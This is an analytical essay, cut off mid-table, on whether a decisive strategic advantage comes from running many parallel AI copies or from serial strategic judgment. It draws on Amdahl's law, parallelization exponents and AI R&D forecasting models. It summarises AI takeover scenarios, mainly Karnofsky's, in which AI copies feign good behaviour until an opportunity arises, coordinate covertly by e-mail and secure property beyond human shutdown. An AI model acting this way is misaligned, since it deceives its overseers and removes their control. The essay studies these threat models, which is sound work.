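# Does Seizing Strategic Advantage Depend on Parallel Labor or on Serial Strategic Insight?

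## What the question asks and how the two views differ

Unlike a human expert, a trained AI system can run as many copies at once. Writers on AI risk have asked for some years whether a company, a government or an AI system acting on its own could use that capacity to gain a dominant position. They disagree about where the power would come from. Some think it would come from the amount of work that millions of copies could do in parallel. Others think it would depend on a few decisions, such as whom to ally with and when to act, which a larger staff would not obviously make easier.

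### A campaign with both kinds of work

In a hypothetical world of six roughly equal states, one state trains an AI system with the skills of a good professional, runs ten million copies of it, and sets out to make the other five obey it. Most of the copies do ordinary jobs, and their income pays for more computers. Some write individually to foreign voters, and others search software for flaws. Very few of the copies need to know what the rest are doing. Computer scientists call such work embarrassingly parallel because it splits into pieces that need almost no communication with one another, so twice as many copies finish it in about half the time.

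Meanwhile the cabinet has to decide whether to move this year or wait, which neighbor to bring in as a partner, what to promise, and how much strength to show. An early move needs a strong partner. A strong partner wants a large promise, and the promise is believable only if the state shows its strength, which alerts everyone else and makes waiting impossible. These decisions are coupled, so nobody can judge one well without knowing how the others come out. In management research, Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *Special Issue Introduction*, use such ties to distinguish strategic decisions from merely important ones. A strategic decision, like each of the cabinet's, depends on other decisions taken at the same time, on what other actors decide, and on decisions at other times.

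Strategic judgment is the ability to choose aims, allies, timing and the use of resources when opponents respond and the result becomes clear only later. The delay sets it apart from most expert work. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman observe in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that engineers can test a bridge design before construction, while nobody can confidently assess a country's long-term strategy until the country has tried it.

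In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda as dangers. He adds strategic decision-making as a separate item, a "virtual Bismarck" that could make the best use of the other three. His central image is a country of 50 million geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, all thinking far faster than people do. The image works well as a warning, but it doesn't help show whether the power comes from numbers, speed or ability, because it assumes all three at once.

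The usual term for what the ambitious state wants is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Nobody has ever dominated the world, so the historical evidence concerns seizures of advantage, which are smaller episodes in which an actor moves quickly from a weaker or equal position to control over rivals. A colonel who takes over a small republic in a weekend has seized advantage but is far from having a decisive strategic advantage. In theory, a country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without a seizure. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country that led in AI might do so through economic growth, with no aggressive act.

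### Work that has to wait

Apart from coupling, work may also resist division because its steps must be done in sequence. The serial depth of a task is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) explain this with sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to reason along a chain. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

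Liu and colleagues define parallel and serial problems in terms of circuits. A problem with an input of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows as a power of N and a depth that grows only as a power of log N. All other problems are inherently serial. Logarithms grow very slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, that of a billion about 30), so a parallel problem can become very large while the chain of steps needed to solve it stays short. Liu and colleagues adopt the widely held assumption that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no such shallow circuit.

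A planner can substitute width for depth by guessing many complete courses of events and checking them all at once, instead of working through one step by step. But the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. If opponents have ten plausible replies to each of the cabinet's moves, ten million copies, each preparing for a different course of events, can cover seven moves. Covering an eighth takes a hundred million.

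This falls well short of proving that strategy is hard to divide among parallel workers. Liu and colleagues stress that their classification describes the worst case, that parallel methods may handle most instances that arise in practice, and that a rough answer may be good enough. A cabinet wants a plan that beats its rivals' plans, which need not be the best possible plan. But they also construct some sequential decision problems in which computing even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial, so accepting a rough answer does not always make parallel work effective. Nobody has shown which of these situations real statecraft resembles.

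Some steps in the chain consist of waiting. If the neighbor takes three weeks to answer an offer, the next offer is delayed by three weeks, no matter how many copies are ready to draft it.

### Three ways of being superintelligent

*Superintelligence 5*, an installment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or system, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, as people can do things that other animals cannot.

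Extra speed and extra workers help with different tasks. The reading-group post gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The post also notes that companies and governments act more slowly than the people in them.

The parallel-labor view relies on collective superintelligence, which a developer gets by running more copies. The strategic-insight view relies mainly on quality superintelligence, though speed also helps when the serial steps consist of thinking rather than waiting.

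The forms of superintelligence may not stay separate, though. Bostrom holds that each could eventually produce the others, so all can ultimately reach the same things even though they differ in what they can do directly. Barak and Edelman compare speed to a processor's clock rate and collective intelligence to massive parallelism. They find quality poorly defined and suspect that it is what emerges when speed and parallelism pass some threshold. If either idea is right, enough labor eventually produces judgment, and the dispute is about the period before that happens, which may be the period that matters in a race for dominance.

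### The positions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stated the parallel-labor view most plainly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). After recounting the usual story about superintelligent schemers, he argues that AI systems no more capable than people could also defeat humanity if they came to rival it in population and resources. He estimates that the first developer could soon run several hundred million copies. He answers the objection that rival AI systems would balance one another: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

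The strongest version of the parallel-labor view still gives strategy a role. A population that large includes planners as good as human ones, and an actor with a big surplus can survive bad plans and try again. The view is weakest in its premise that the AI systems coordinate with each other, which Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose. In his scenario, they mostly behave well until they see an opportunity to act together. Recognizing that opportunity is a coupled decision, the kind that the other side thinks decisive. Karnofsky's comparison with civil wars and revolutions suggests the reply that people of ordinary ability have sometimes recognized the right moment.

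Nobody holds the strategic-insight view in so pure a form, though Bostrom comes nearest. His list of "cognitive superpowers", as *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, puts strategizing (the skill of achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition) in a separate category from hacking, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. But strategizing is one of six superpowers on the list, and Bostrom thinks an AI system strong in one might use it to acquire others.

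The strongest version of this view goes further than he does. It holds that a few interdependent decisions settle who wins between rivals with broadly comparable means. A side that gets them right can beat a richer one, and the richer side cannot compensate by adding staff, because someone has to weigh the decisions together. Proponents' favorite historical example is the small Spanish expeditions that overthrew the Aztec and Inca states.

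In *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013), the economist Eric Van den Steen gives a formal reason to think that so few choices could matter so much. He defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". In his model, each member of an organization makes one choice and knows little about the other choices. Without guidance, the members make choices that are individually sensible but do not fit together. A strategist can investigate some of the choices first and announce them. In an example with 1,000 choices that all interact equally, the strategist investigates at most six or seven, even when investigating is free. If everyone shares an objective, announcing one choice is enough.

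This is good evidence that a few decisions can organize a vast amount of other work, but much weaker evidence that those decisions take insight. Van den Steen finds that uncertainty makes strategy valuable because people cannot predict one another and so cannot align, rather than because the right choice is hard to find. The example also has no enemy. Copies that really shared an objective might need very little of this internal strategy, which supports the parallel-labor view.

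Barak and Edelman take a third position. They agree that strategy is a separate skill but deny that AI would gain much from it, because they think the distant future is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help. Someone can therefore believe that strategic decisions settle conflicts and still expect no AI system to win by making them. This view doesn't by itself rule out AI winning by numbers. Barak and Edelman's separate argument against that is that people would have powerful AI tools of their own.

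### Sequence, ability and outcome

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three separate claims about a decision as one: that it depends on earlier steps and so has to wait for them, that it requires rare ability, and that it settles the outcome.

A decision can be serial, meaning that its steps must happen in order, even when each step is easy. Liu and colleagues use the example of Rule 110, a line of cells that switch on and off according to eight simple rules. The rules are easy to apply, but in general the only efficient way to learn the line's state many steps later is to work through every step before it, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten that work. Similarly, a treaty may need a signature, then a vote, then another government's vote.

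Work can also be both hard and divisible. If a hundred unsolved problems in separate fields each demand exceptional talent, a hundred exceptional AI copies can take one each. Great strategists are rare among people because nobody can duplicate them, but once one AI system has the ability, every copy has it. Rarity among humans is therefore a poor argument against parallel labor. The strategic-insight view has to rest on coupling between parts of the work, or on a quality of judgment that none of the copies has.

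A decision can settle the outcome without requiring much ability. Six allied armies that must attack on the same day may win or lose depending on whether they agree on a date, though almost any date would do and a clerk could pick it. Extraordinary ability also doesn't always bring power. A world chess championship is serial and takes such ability, but no government falls because of it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has criticized the step from ability to power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he notes that Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a human to a human and a mouse, and asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since the elephant has a much larger brain but does not rule the mouse.

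### Necessary inputs and bottlenecks

The useful question is whether labor or judgment was the bottleneck in a campaign, meaning the input whose increase would have improved the result most because the others were already plentiful. Showing that one of them was necessary proves little, since any real campaign needs both.

Suppose that each front in the campaign takes 100,000 hours of work and one sound decision. The number of fronts won is then

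F = min(L / 100,000, J),

where L is hours of labor and J is the number of sound decisions. With a million hours and three sound decisions, the state wins three fronts. Doubling the labor changes nothing, while a fourth sound decision wins a fourth front. Now cut the labor to 200,000 hours. The state wins two fronts, and further good decisions are worthless to it. Both inputs were necessary throughout, and the bottleneck moved from one to the other. In practice inputs can partly replace each other, which softens the picture without changing it.

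In a more realistic case, Forethought's post treats the thinking that AI systems supply as strongly complementary to manual labor, machines and raw materials, most of which lie outside any one country. If several American AI companies compete to instruct workers in German factories, the factory owners might capture most of the gain because instructions would be abundant and factories scarce, even though the factories couldn't make the new products without the instructions.

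Barak and Edelman make a similar claim about intelligence in general. They argue that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since the invention of language. In their view, Newton surpassed Archimedes because he came later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter. They allow that brilliant people like Newton may have been crucial to speeding up the Scientific Revolution. This concession matters little for humanity's long-run progress but a great deal in a race, where speed decides the winner.

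The mix of inputs also differs between past campaigns and the imagined one. A commander who was always short of soldiers, clerks and money may have had more good judgment than there were resources to act on. If the same commander had ten million tireless copies, judgment might become the scarce input, unless computers, factories or the patience of allies ran out first.

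## How to calculate what more copies can achieve

Suppose the ambitious state has a project that would take a single copy a million hours, or about 114 years. A chain of steps that must happen in order accounts for 1,000 of those hours, and the other 999,000 divide perfectly among any number of copies. The time in hours that N copies need is then

T = 1,000 + 999,000 / N.

| Copies | Hours to finish |
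|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,990 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million saves about nine hours out of six weeks. Doubling the thinking speed of the original 100,000 would halve every step, both inside and outside the chain, and cut the total to about 505 hours. Extra copies save a lot of time until there are about 1,000 of them, when the divisible part takes as long as the chain, but soon afterwards each added copy saves very little.

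In general, if a share s of the work is sequential, N copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

This factor can't exceed 1/s, however large N gets. In the example, that limit is 1,000. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much. He put the sequential share of real programs at about 40 percent, as HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts. He thought programmers might halve that share but would never cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that parallel computing would speed programs up at most five to seven times.

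The law is algebra, but the forecast also relied on a guess about s. Any claim about how much copies would speed up a political campaign relies on one too, because nobody has measured s for such a campaign. Faster thinking also helps less when some of the sequential hours are spent waiting. If 400 of the 1,000 sequential hours are spent waiting for a foreign government's reply or a physical experiment's result, doubling the thinking speed reduces the total only to about 705 hours.

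Gustafson's law, from 1988, is based on the observation that people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, so it fixes the deadline instead of the size of the job. If the deadline is 2,000 hours and the chain takes 1,000, each copy has 1,000 hours left for divisible work. A hundred thousand copies can then do 100 million hours of such work, and a million copies can do a billion. If the chain takes up a share s′ of the elapsed time, N copies accomplish s′ + (1 − s′)N times as much as one copy would, which grows without limit as N increases.

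The two laws are compatible, and which one matters depends on whether a larger job would be useful. The state can benefit from sending ten times as many letters to foreign voters, at least until the voters stop reading them, but it needs only one decision about whether to move this year.

### The parallelization exponent

Both laws assume that the divisible part of the work can be split among workers without loss. In practice, workers duplicate one another's efforts and spend time keeping each other informed. Economists and forecasters of AI progress usually represent this loss with one number, the parallelization exponent λ, and count N workers as N^λ.

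| λ | 1,000 copies count as | 1,000,000 copies count as | Gain from ten times more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 126 | about 15,800 | 5.0 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 3.2 times |
| 0.4 | 16 | 251 | 2.5 times |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 1.6 times |

Small differences in λ matter a great deal with millions of copies. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula sets no ceiling on the gain from adding copies. Every tenfold increase in copies brings the same percentage gain, however many are already running.

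The exponent λ reduces the gain from extra copies but not the gain from faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They set λ at 0.6 and assume that labor contributes half of software progress and computing power for experiments contributes the rest. The extra copies then speed up progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8 times, and the faster thinking speeds it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. The combined speedup is about 15 times.

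Davidson and Houlden write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about the value of the parameter set to 0.6 here. In their simulations, they let the product of λ and labor's share vary from 0.15 to 0.6, a wide range for an exponent.

The broadest evidence comes from economics, where growth theorists call the same loss "stepping on toes". *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. At 0.2, a thousand researchers count as about four. Estimates are higher in studies that measure research by labor. One likely reason is that some extra research money goes to higher salaries, so doubling a budget doesn't double the staff. The average is therefore a doubtful guide to what doubling the number of copies would do.

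A sanity check helps more than the averages do. At λ = 0.4, a thousand average engineers at an AI company accomplish no more than one of them thinking 16 times as fast, which is very hard to believe. But the same exponent implies that a thousand engineers match a hundred thinking 2.5 times as fast, which sounds about right. Probably no single λ holds over the whole range, and the penalty for adding people grows with the size of the team. Extrapolating from companies of a few thousand people to populations of millions would then likely overstate what the extra copies can achieve.

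Values of λ measured on people also may not carry over to copies of one AI system. Copies can share a context instantly, which should raise λ, but they also tend to have the same ideas, which should lower it. Researchers have begun to measure both effects in experiments on teams of AI agents.

### Three imaginary companies

One way around the missing data is to imagine having less labor and estimate how much less would get done. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three hypothetical AI companies with the same total computing budget, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

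| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | As at leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

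NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has handed its research to 200,000 AI copies. Each copy is as good as the best human researchers and works 50 times as fast, so the company does 50 years of work in one calendar year.

SlowCorp, with one week and 800 middling researchers, would surely achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that moving down to SlowCorp would greatly slow progress but moving up to AutomatedCorp would hardly speed it up has to explain why returns to labor should flatten out at just the staffing level companies happen to have. Aliens who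 thought 50 times more slowly than people could wrongly make the same argument about their own level.

The critics who replied to the post mostly dispute this symmetry. The most damaging objection is that AI companies have fitted their methods to their current ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp would do badly if it started today, because it would have 625,000 chips per researcher and only one week, which is less time than today's training runs take. A SlowCorp that had grown up under those conditions would have automated far more of its work and learned to train models in a day, and it might do respectably. The comparison needs this second kind of company, and the critic admits that nobody has much intuition about it. The objection therefore removes much of the reason for believing any particular number, though it doesn't show that 20 is too high.

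Another critic argues that experiments near the scale of the largest training runs are the scarce input, because ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones. More labor can't create more of those experiments with a fixed number of chips. The defense is that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models, giving up roughly four years of algorithmic progress, and then run many experiments near that smaller scale. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the smaller scale speeds up everything else.

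A third criticism is that parallel groups would duplicate each other's work. One commenter argues that a thousand research groups working side by side might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and would lower the estimate from 20 to 10. The reply in the discussion is that even with a harsh exponent of 0.4, 50 times more workers would increase speed fivefold, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster.

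Greenblatt and Lifland had already discounted headcount severely. Their numbers imply λ = 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and λ = 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so 50 times more researchers count as only about three times more. Nearly all of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed and quality, so the comparison is not good evidence of what a large number of copies could do.

### Coding labor and research taste

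The exponent applies to research as a whole, but researchers do several kinds of work, and AI may speed up only some of them. The evaluation group METR (2026) considers a simple case where researchers spend half their time coding, AI makes coding eight times as productive, and nothing else improves. Under a standard production formula, their output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Under Amdahl's law, it is multiplied by only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, because coding and thinking are needed in fixed proportion, whereas under the production formula extra code can make up for some missing thought, for instance by testing more variants.

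The AI Futures Model separates the kinds of work in more detail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, published it in December 2025. The two main skills in the model are coding labor and research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

The calculation first adds up the coding labor of humans and AI systems, assuming that a surplus on one coding task does little to make up for a shortage on another. It then raises the total to the power λ = 0.5, so a hundred times more coding labor counts as ten times more. Next, it combines this figure with the computing power available for experiments, which also has diminishing returns (an exponent of 0.65), to get the rate at which the company completes experiments. Finally, it multiplies that rate by research taste to get research effort.

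In the model, taste multiplies research effort directly, with no exponent to reduce its effect. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Raising a company's taste from the first level to the second therefore multiplies its research effort by 3.7. To get the same gain from coding labor, the company would need about 14 times as many coders, even if experiments kept pace with them. Experiments wouldn't keep pace, because computing power is limited. How much this would hold back research is very uncertain. The modelers' 90 percent interval for the speed of research with infinite coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

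In the model, an AI system's taste depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better taste leads to better software, which in turn improves taste. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates even without more coders or chips. With Lifland's parameter values, this has a 38 percent probability.

In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), optimists and skeptics alike also separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants said that AI systems can generate ideas in bulk, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. If they are right, more copies help with generating ideas, which is already easy.

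The model has a flaw that matters to the debate about strategy. It probably understates what rare judgment is worth, because it calculates a company's taste as the average over its researchers. One researcher with a taste of 3.7 among 999 median colleagues raises the average to only 1.0027. But companies do let a few people set directions for the rest, and if that researcher chose everyone's experiments, the company's taste might rise to nearly 3.7. The modelers have said that they meant to replace the average and ran out of time. The flaw matters less once AI systems do the work, because all copies of a system have the same taste.

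The AI Futures Project's 2026 update concerns timing more than structure. It adds two ways to estimate the effective compute needed to fully automate coding, one from how much AI already speeds up research and one from revenue, and combines the resulting forecasts in a weighted mixture. The values for taste are still educated guesses.

### A ceiling on usable effort

N^λ has no upper limit, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, rejects this as plainly false. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, install them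 and test them, probably in several rounds.

He proposes that effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would be one such technology, because engineers could test many changes on it at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. If the available tools can make use of only 10,000 copies, running a million produces no more than running 10,000 until someone improves the tools. Improving them is also research, so the same limit applies.

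Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how quickly the ceiling rises once AI does all AI research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling makes no difference, and conventional models of explosive progress hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later.
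- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off an endless acceleration.

Historical data can't distinguish these cases because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. He also expects a large one-time jump when copies replace people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. He allows for gains that don't depend on the number of copies, such as each copy becoming more intelligent. But he argues that present systems have such similar biases that extra copies may add little. For the same reason, he suspects that quantum mechanics would have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and Niels Bohr.

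To find the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same fixed period to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The period is fixed because research slows down both from crowding and because ideas get harder to find, and letting time vary would mix these two effects together. The experimenters would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then measure how far that point moves with better coordination tools. Another approach would be to sort past improvements to NanoGPT into those that people could have found at the same time and those that worked only once an earlier one was in place.

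METR (2026) published measurements on the NanoGPT "speedrun", a public contest to train the model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor, as a first step toward finding the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI agents. This estimate doesn't show how many agents can usefully work at the same time, which Trammell's model requires.

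A ceiling can also come from tasks that AI systems can't do at all. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity with unlimited computing power can't exceed

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where L is human labor, α measures the range of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Take α = 0.9. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), the ceiling is ten times what the humans could do alone, which is Amdahl's limit with the human-only tasks in place of the sequential ones. If they substitute moderately (σ = 0.5), it is a hundred times. More copies bring research closer to the ceiling, but only more capable AI raises it.

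Some economists expect automation to overcome bottlenecks like this. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Within six years, it reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time. In their model, this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Trammell's ceiling is harder to remove this way, because it could still bind after AI had taken over every task.

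### What changes when there is an opponent

All of these models describe research, where no opponent is trying to make the problem harder. A rival state will use its own copies to undo the first state's work, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' effective labor. At λ = 0.5, a state with ten times as many copies as its rival has only 3.2 times the effective labor. If both sides double their copies, each gets more done, but that ratio stays the same.

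The models also have no term for two problems that make trial and error harder in strategy than in research. A laboratory can try a thousand ideas, discard 990 and share the remaining ten with every copy without repeating the work. A cabinet can't test a thousand alliance proposals this way, because the first few would reveal its plans to its neighbors. It also sometimes gets only one attempt, in which several linked decisions all have to go right.

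Another problem with treating strategic judgment as a kind of research taste is that it is harder to learn from experience. Researchers acquire taste by running experiments and seeing which ones prove useful, and AI systems could do the same very quickly. Wars and alliances provide few cases to learn from, and their results take years to appear. An AI system might still learn strategy well from history, games and simulations, but the figures for research taste are no evidence that it would.

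Finally, in a contest, the opponent partly determines how much time is available. In the million-hour project, 100,000 copies needed about 1,010 hours. If the rival states need 800 hours to notice the danger and form an alliance, the project fails however many copies it uses, because the chain alone takes 1,000 hours. Copies that think twice as fast would finish in time, provided that the chain consists of thinking. But the rivals can add delays that faster thinking doesn't shorten, for example by taking another three weeks to answer a letter.

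## Economic labor as a route to dominance

Most economic work doesn't require waiting for a rival to respond. An AI copy can write software or design a pump regardless of what neighboring states are doing, so a large population of copies should matter more here than in diplomacy. Karnofsky's 2022 argument relies on this kind of work, and his figure of several hundred million copies comes from a short calculation.

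### How training compute becomes a workforce

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He supposed that a system able to do any job a person can do from a computer would appear around 2036. He put the cost of training it at about 10^30 arithmetic operations and the cost of running one copy at about 10^14 operations per second. With as much computing as the training took, the developer could run one copy for

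10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6 percent of the world's five billion people of working age.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If a copy needed ten times as much computing to run, the same total would support only 30 million. The calculation also leaves out how long the training takes. A developer that trained the system in a year has enough machines to run 300 million copies at once indefinitely. A developer that trained it in three months must have four times as many machines, enough to run 1.2 billion copies.

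Karnofsky's 2022 figure rested on guesses about a machine then 14 years away, and later writers have assumed smaller populations. Amodei's country of geniuses has 50 million inhabitants, and AutomatedCorp's 200,000 fast copies do the work of ten million people at human speed. These numbers are also assumptions rather than counts, chosen to make a point. Compared with them, Karnofsky's figure could be 6 or 30 times too high for the first years, even before any discount for duplicated effort (the exponent λ).

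Karnofsky treats the several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies earn money from research, software and financial trading, and spend it on computers to run more copies. Others look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. In his scenario, the copies are working against humanity, so they also need property where nobody can switch them off. They get it through human partners and grow strong enough there that governments hesitate to attack, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

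Earning money is ordinary business that a hundred million copies can do in parallel. Karnofsky says much less about the strategic judgment needed to choose partners who will keep quiet and to know when a government will hesitate. In a note to the essay, he suggests that the copies could coordinate by opening e-mail accounts and writing to each other.

### Can an economy use so many workers?

A company that hired a hundred million people at once would have no equipment for most of them and nobody to direct them. Critics of the argument from numbers can raise the same objection about a whole economy.

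A shortage of equipment limits how much extra workers can raise output. In a standard production formula, with machines and buildings fixed and labor earning 70 percent of income, output rises with the 0.7 power of labor. Adding 300 million average workers to a workforce of five billion would then raise world output by about 4 percent, which an economy could easily absorb. Ten billion copies would triple the workforce but multiply output by only about 2.2. Even that estimate is too high, because the formula assumes the copies can replace any worker, including bricklayers.

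The usual reply to the shortage of direction is that AI copies can manage other copies. If each manager directs ten others, 300 million workers need about 33 million managers in nine layers. A human organization would take decades to find and train that many. An AI developer can start running them as soon as it has the computers, and each manager will be as capable as the workers it directs.

This reply is convincing for work that a manager can check easily, such as a program that passes or fails its tests. It is weaker where someone has to decide what is worth doing. A mistake in the top layer sends 300 million copies in the wrong direction, and a manager with the same abilities and blind spots as its subordinates may not notice. So the strength of the reply depends on what current systems can do alone, and on how well they do it when no test exists.

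### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR measures this with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

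The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

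Running copies in parallel can make an unreliable model more useful for long projects if a test can reveal failures. A model that fails half the time would complete a chain of ten tasks about once in a thousand attempts. With a test, the operator can give each task to five copies and keep an answer that passes. If the copies fail independently, each step succeeds 97 percent of the time and the whole chain about 73 percent. The real gain is smaller, since a model may solve half the tasks every time and the other half never. Without a test, the operator has no way to choose among the five answers.

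Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes METR's trials of tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are a small sample, and Kinniment and colleagues also report improvement on work that is hard to score. Still, designing a useful evaluation resembles what a manager copy would have to do when nobody has supplied a test.

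Outside analysts have questioned the time-horizon estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so early doublings are less impressive than later ones.

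The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

A more damaging criticism is that benchmarks overstate how well AI does ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses benchmark scores to reconstruct time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. The results are 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI gives for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these horizons itself, and some of the gap may come from assignments that nobody could complete as stated. But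 an AI workforce would have to make money from assignments like those, and Karnofsky assumed AI workers as capable as people.

### Growing faster by being bigger

Karnofsky's copies win by outnumbering people, but Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, asks whether a country could win through economic growth. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

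Davidson thinks this could change once AI does both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labor, and the labor into more output. In the simplest version, the growth rate is k × Y, where Y is the size of the economy and k is a constant, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from Y₀, output after time t is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

The formula reaches infinity at time 1/(kY₀). No real economy can do that, but the growth before that time shows how the argument works. Suppose a leading bloc produces 60 units and the rest of the world produces 40, with no trade or copying between them.

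| Time elapsed, as a share of the leader's 1/(kY₀) | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 99.5% | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

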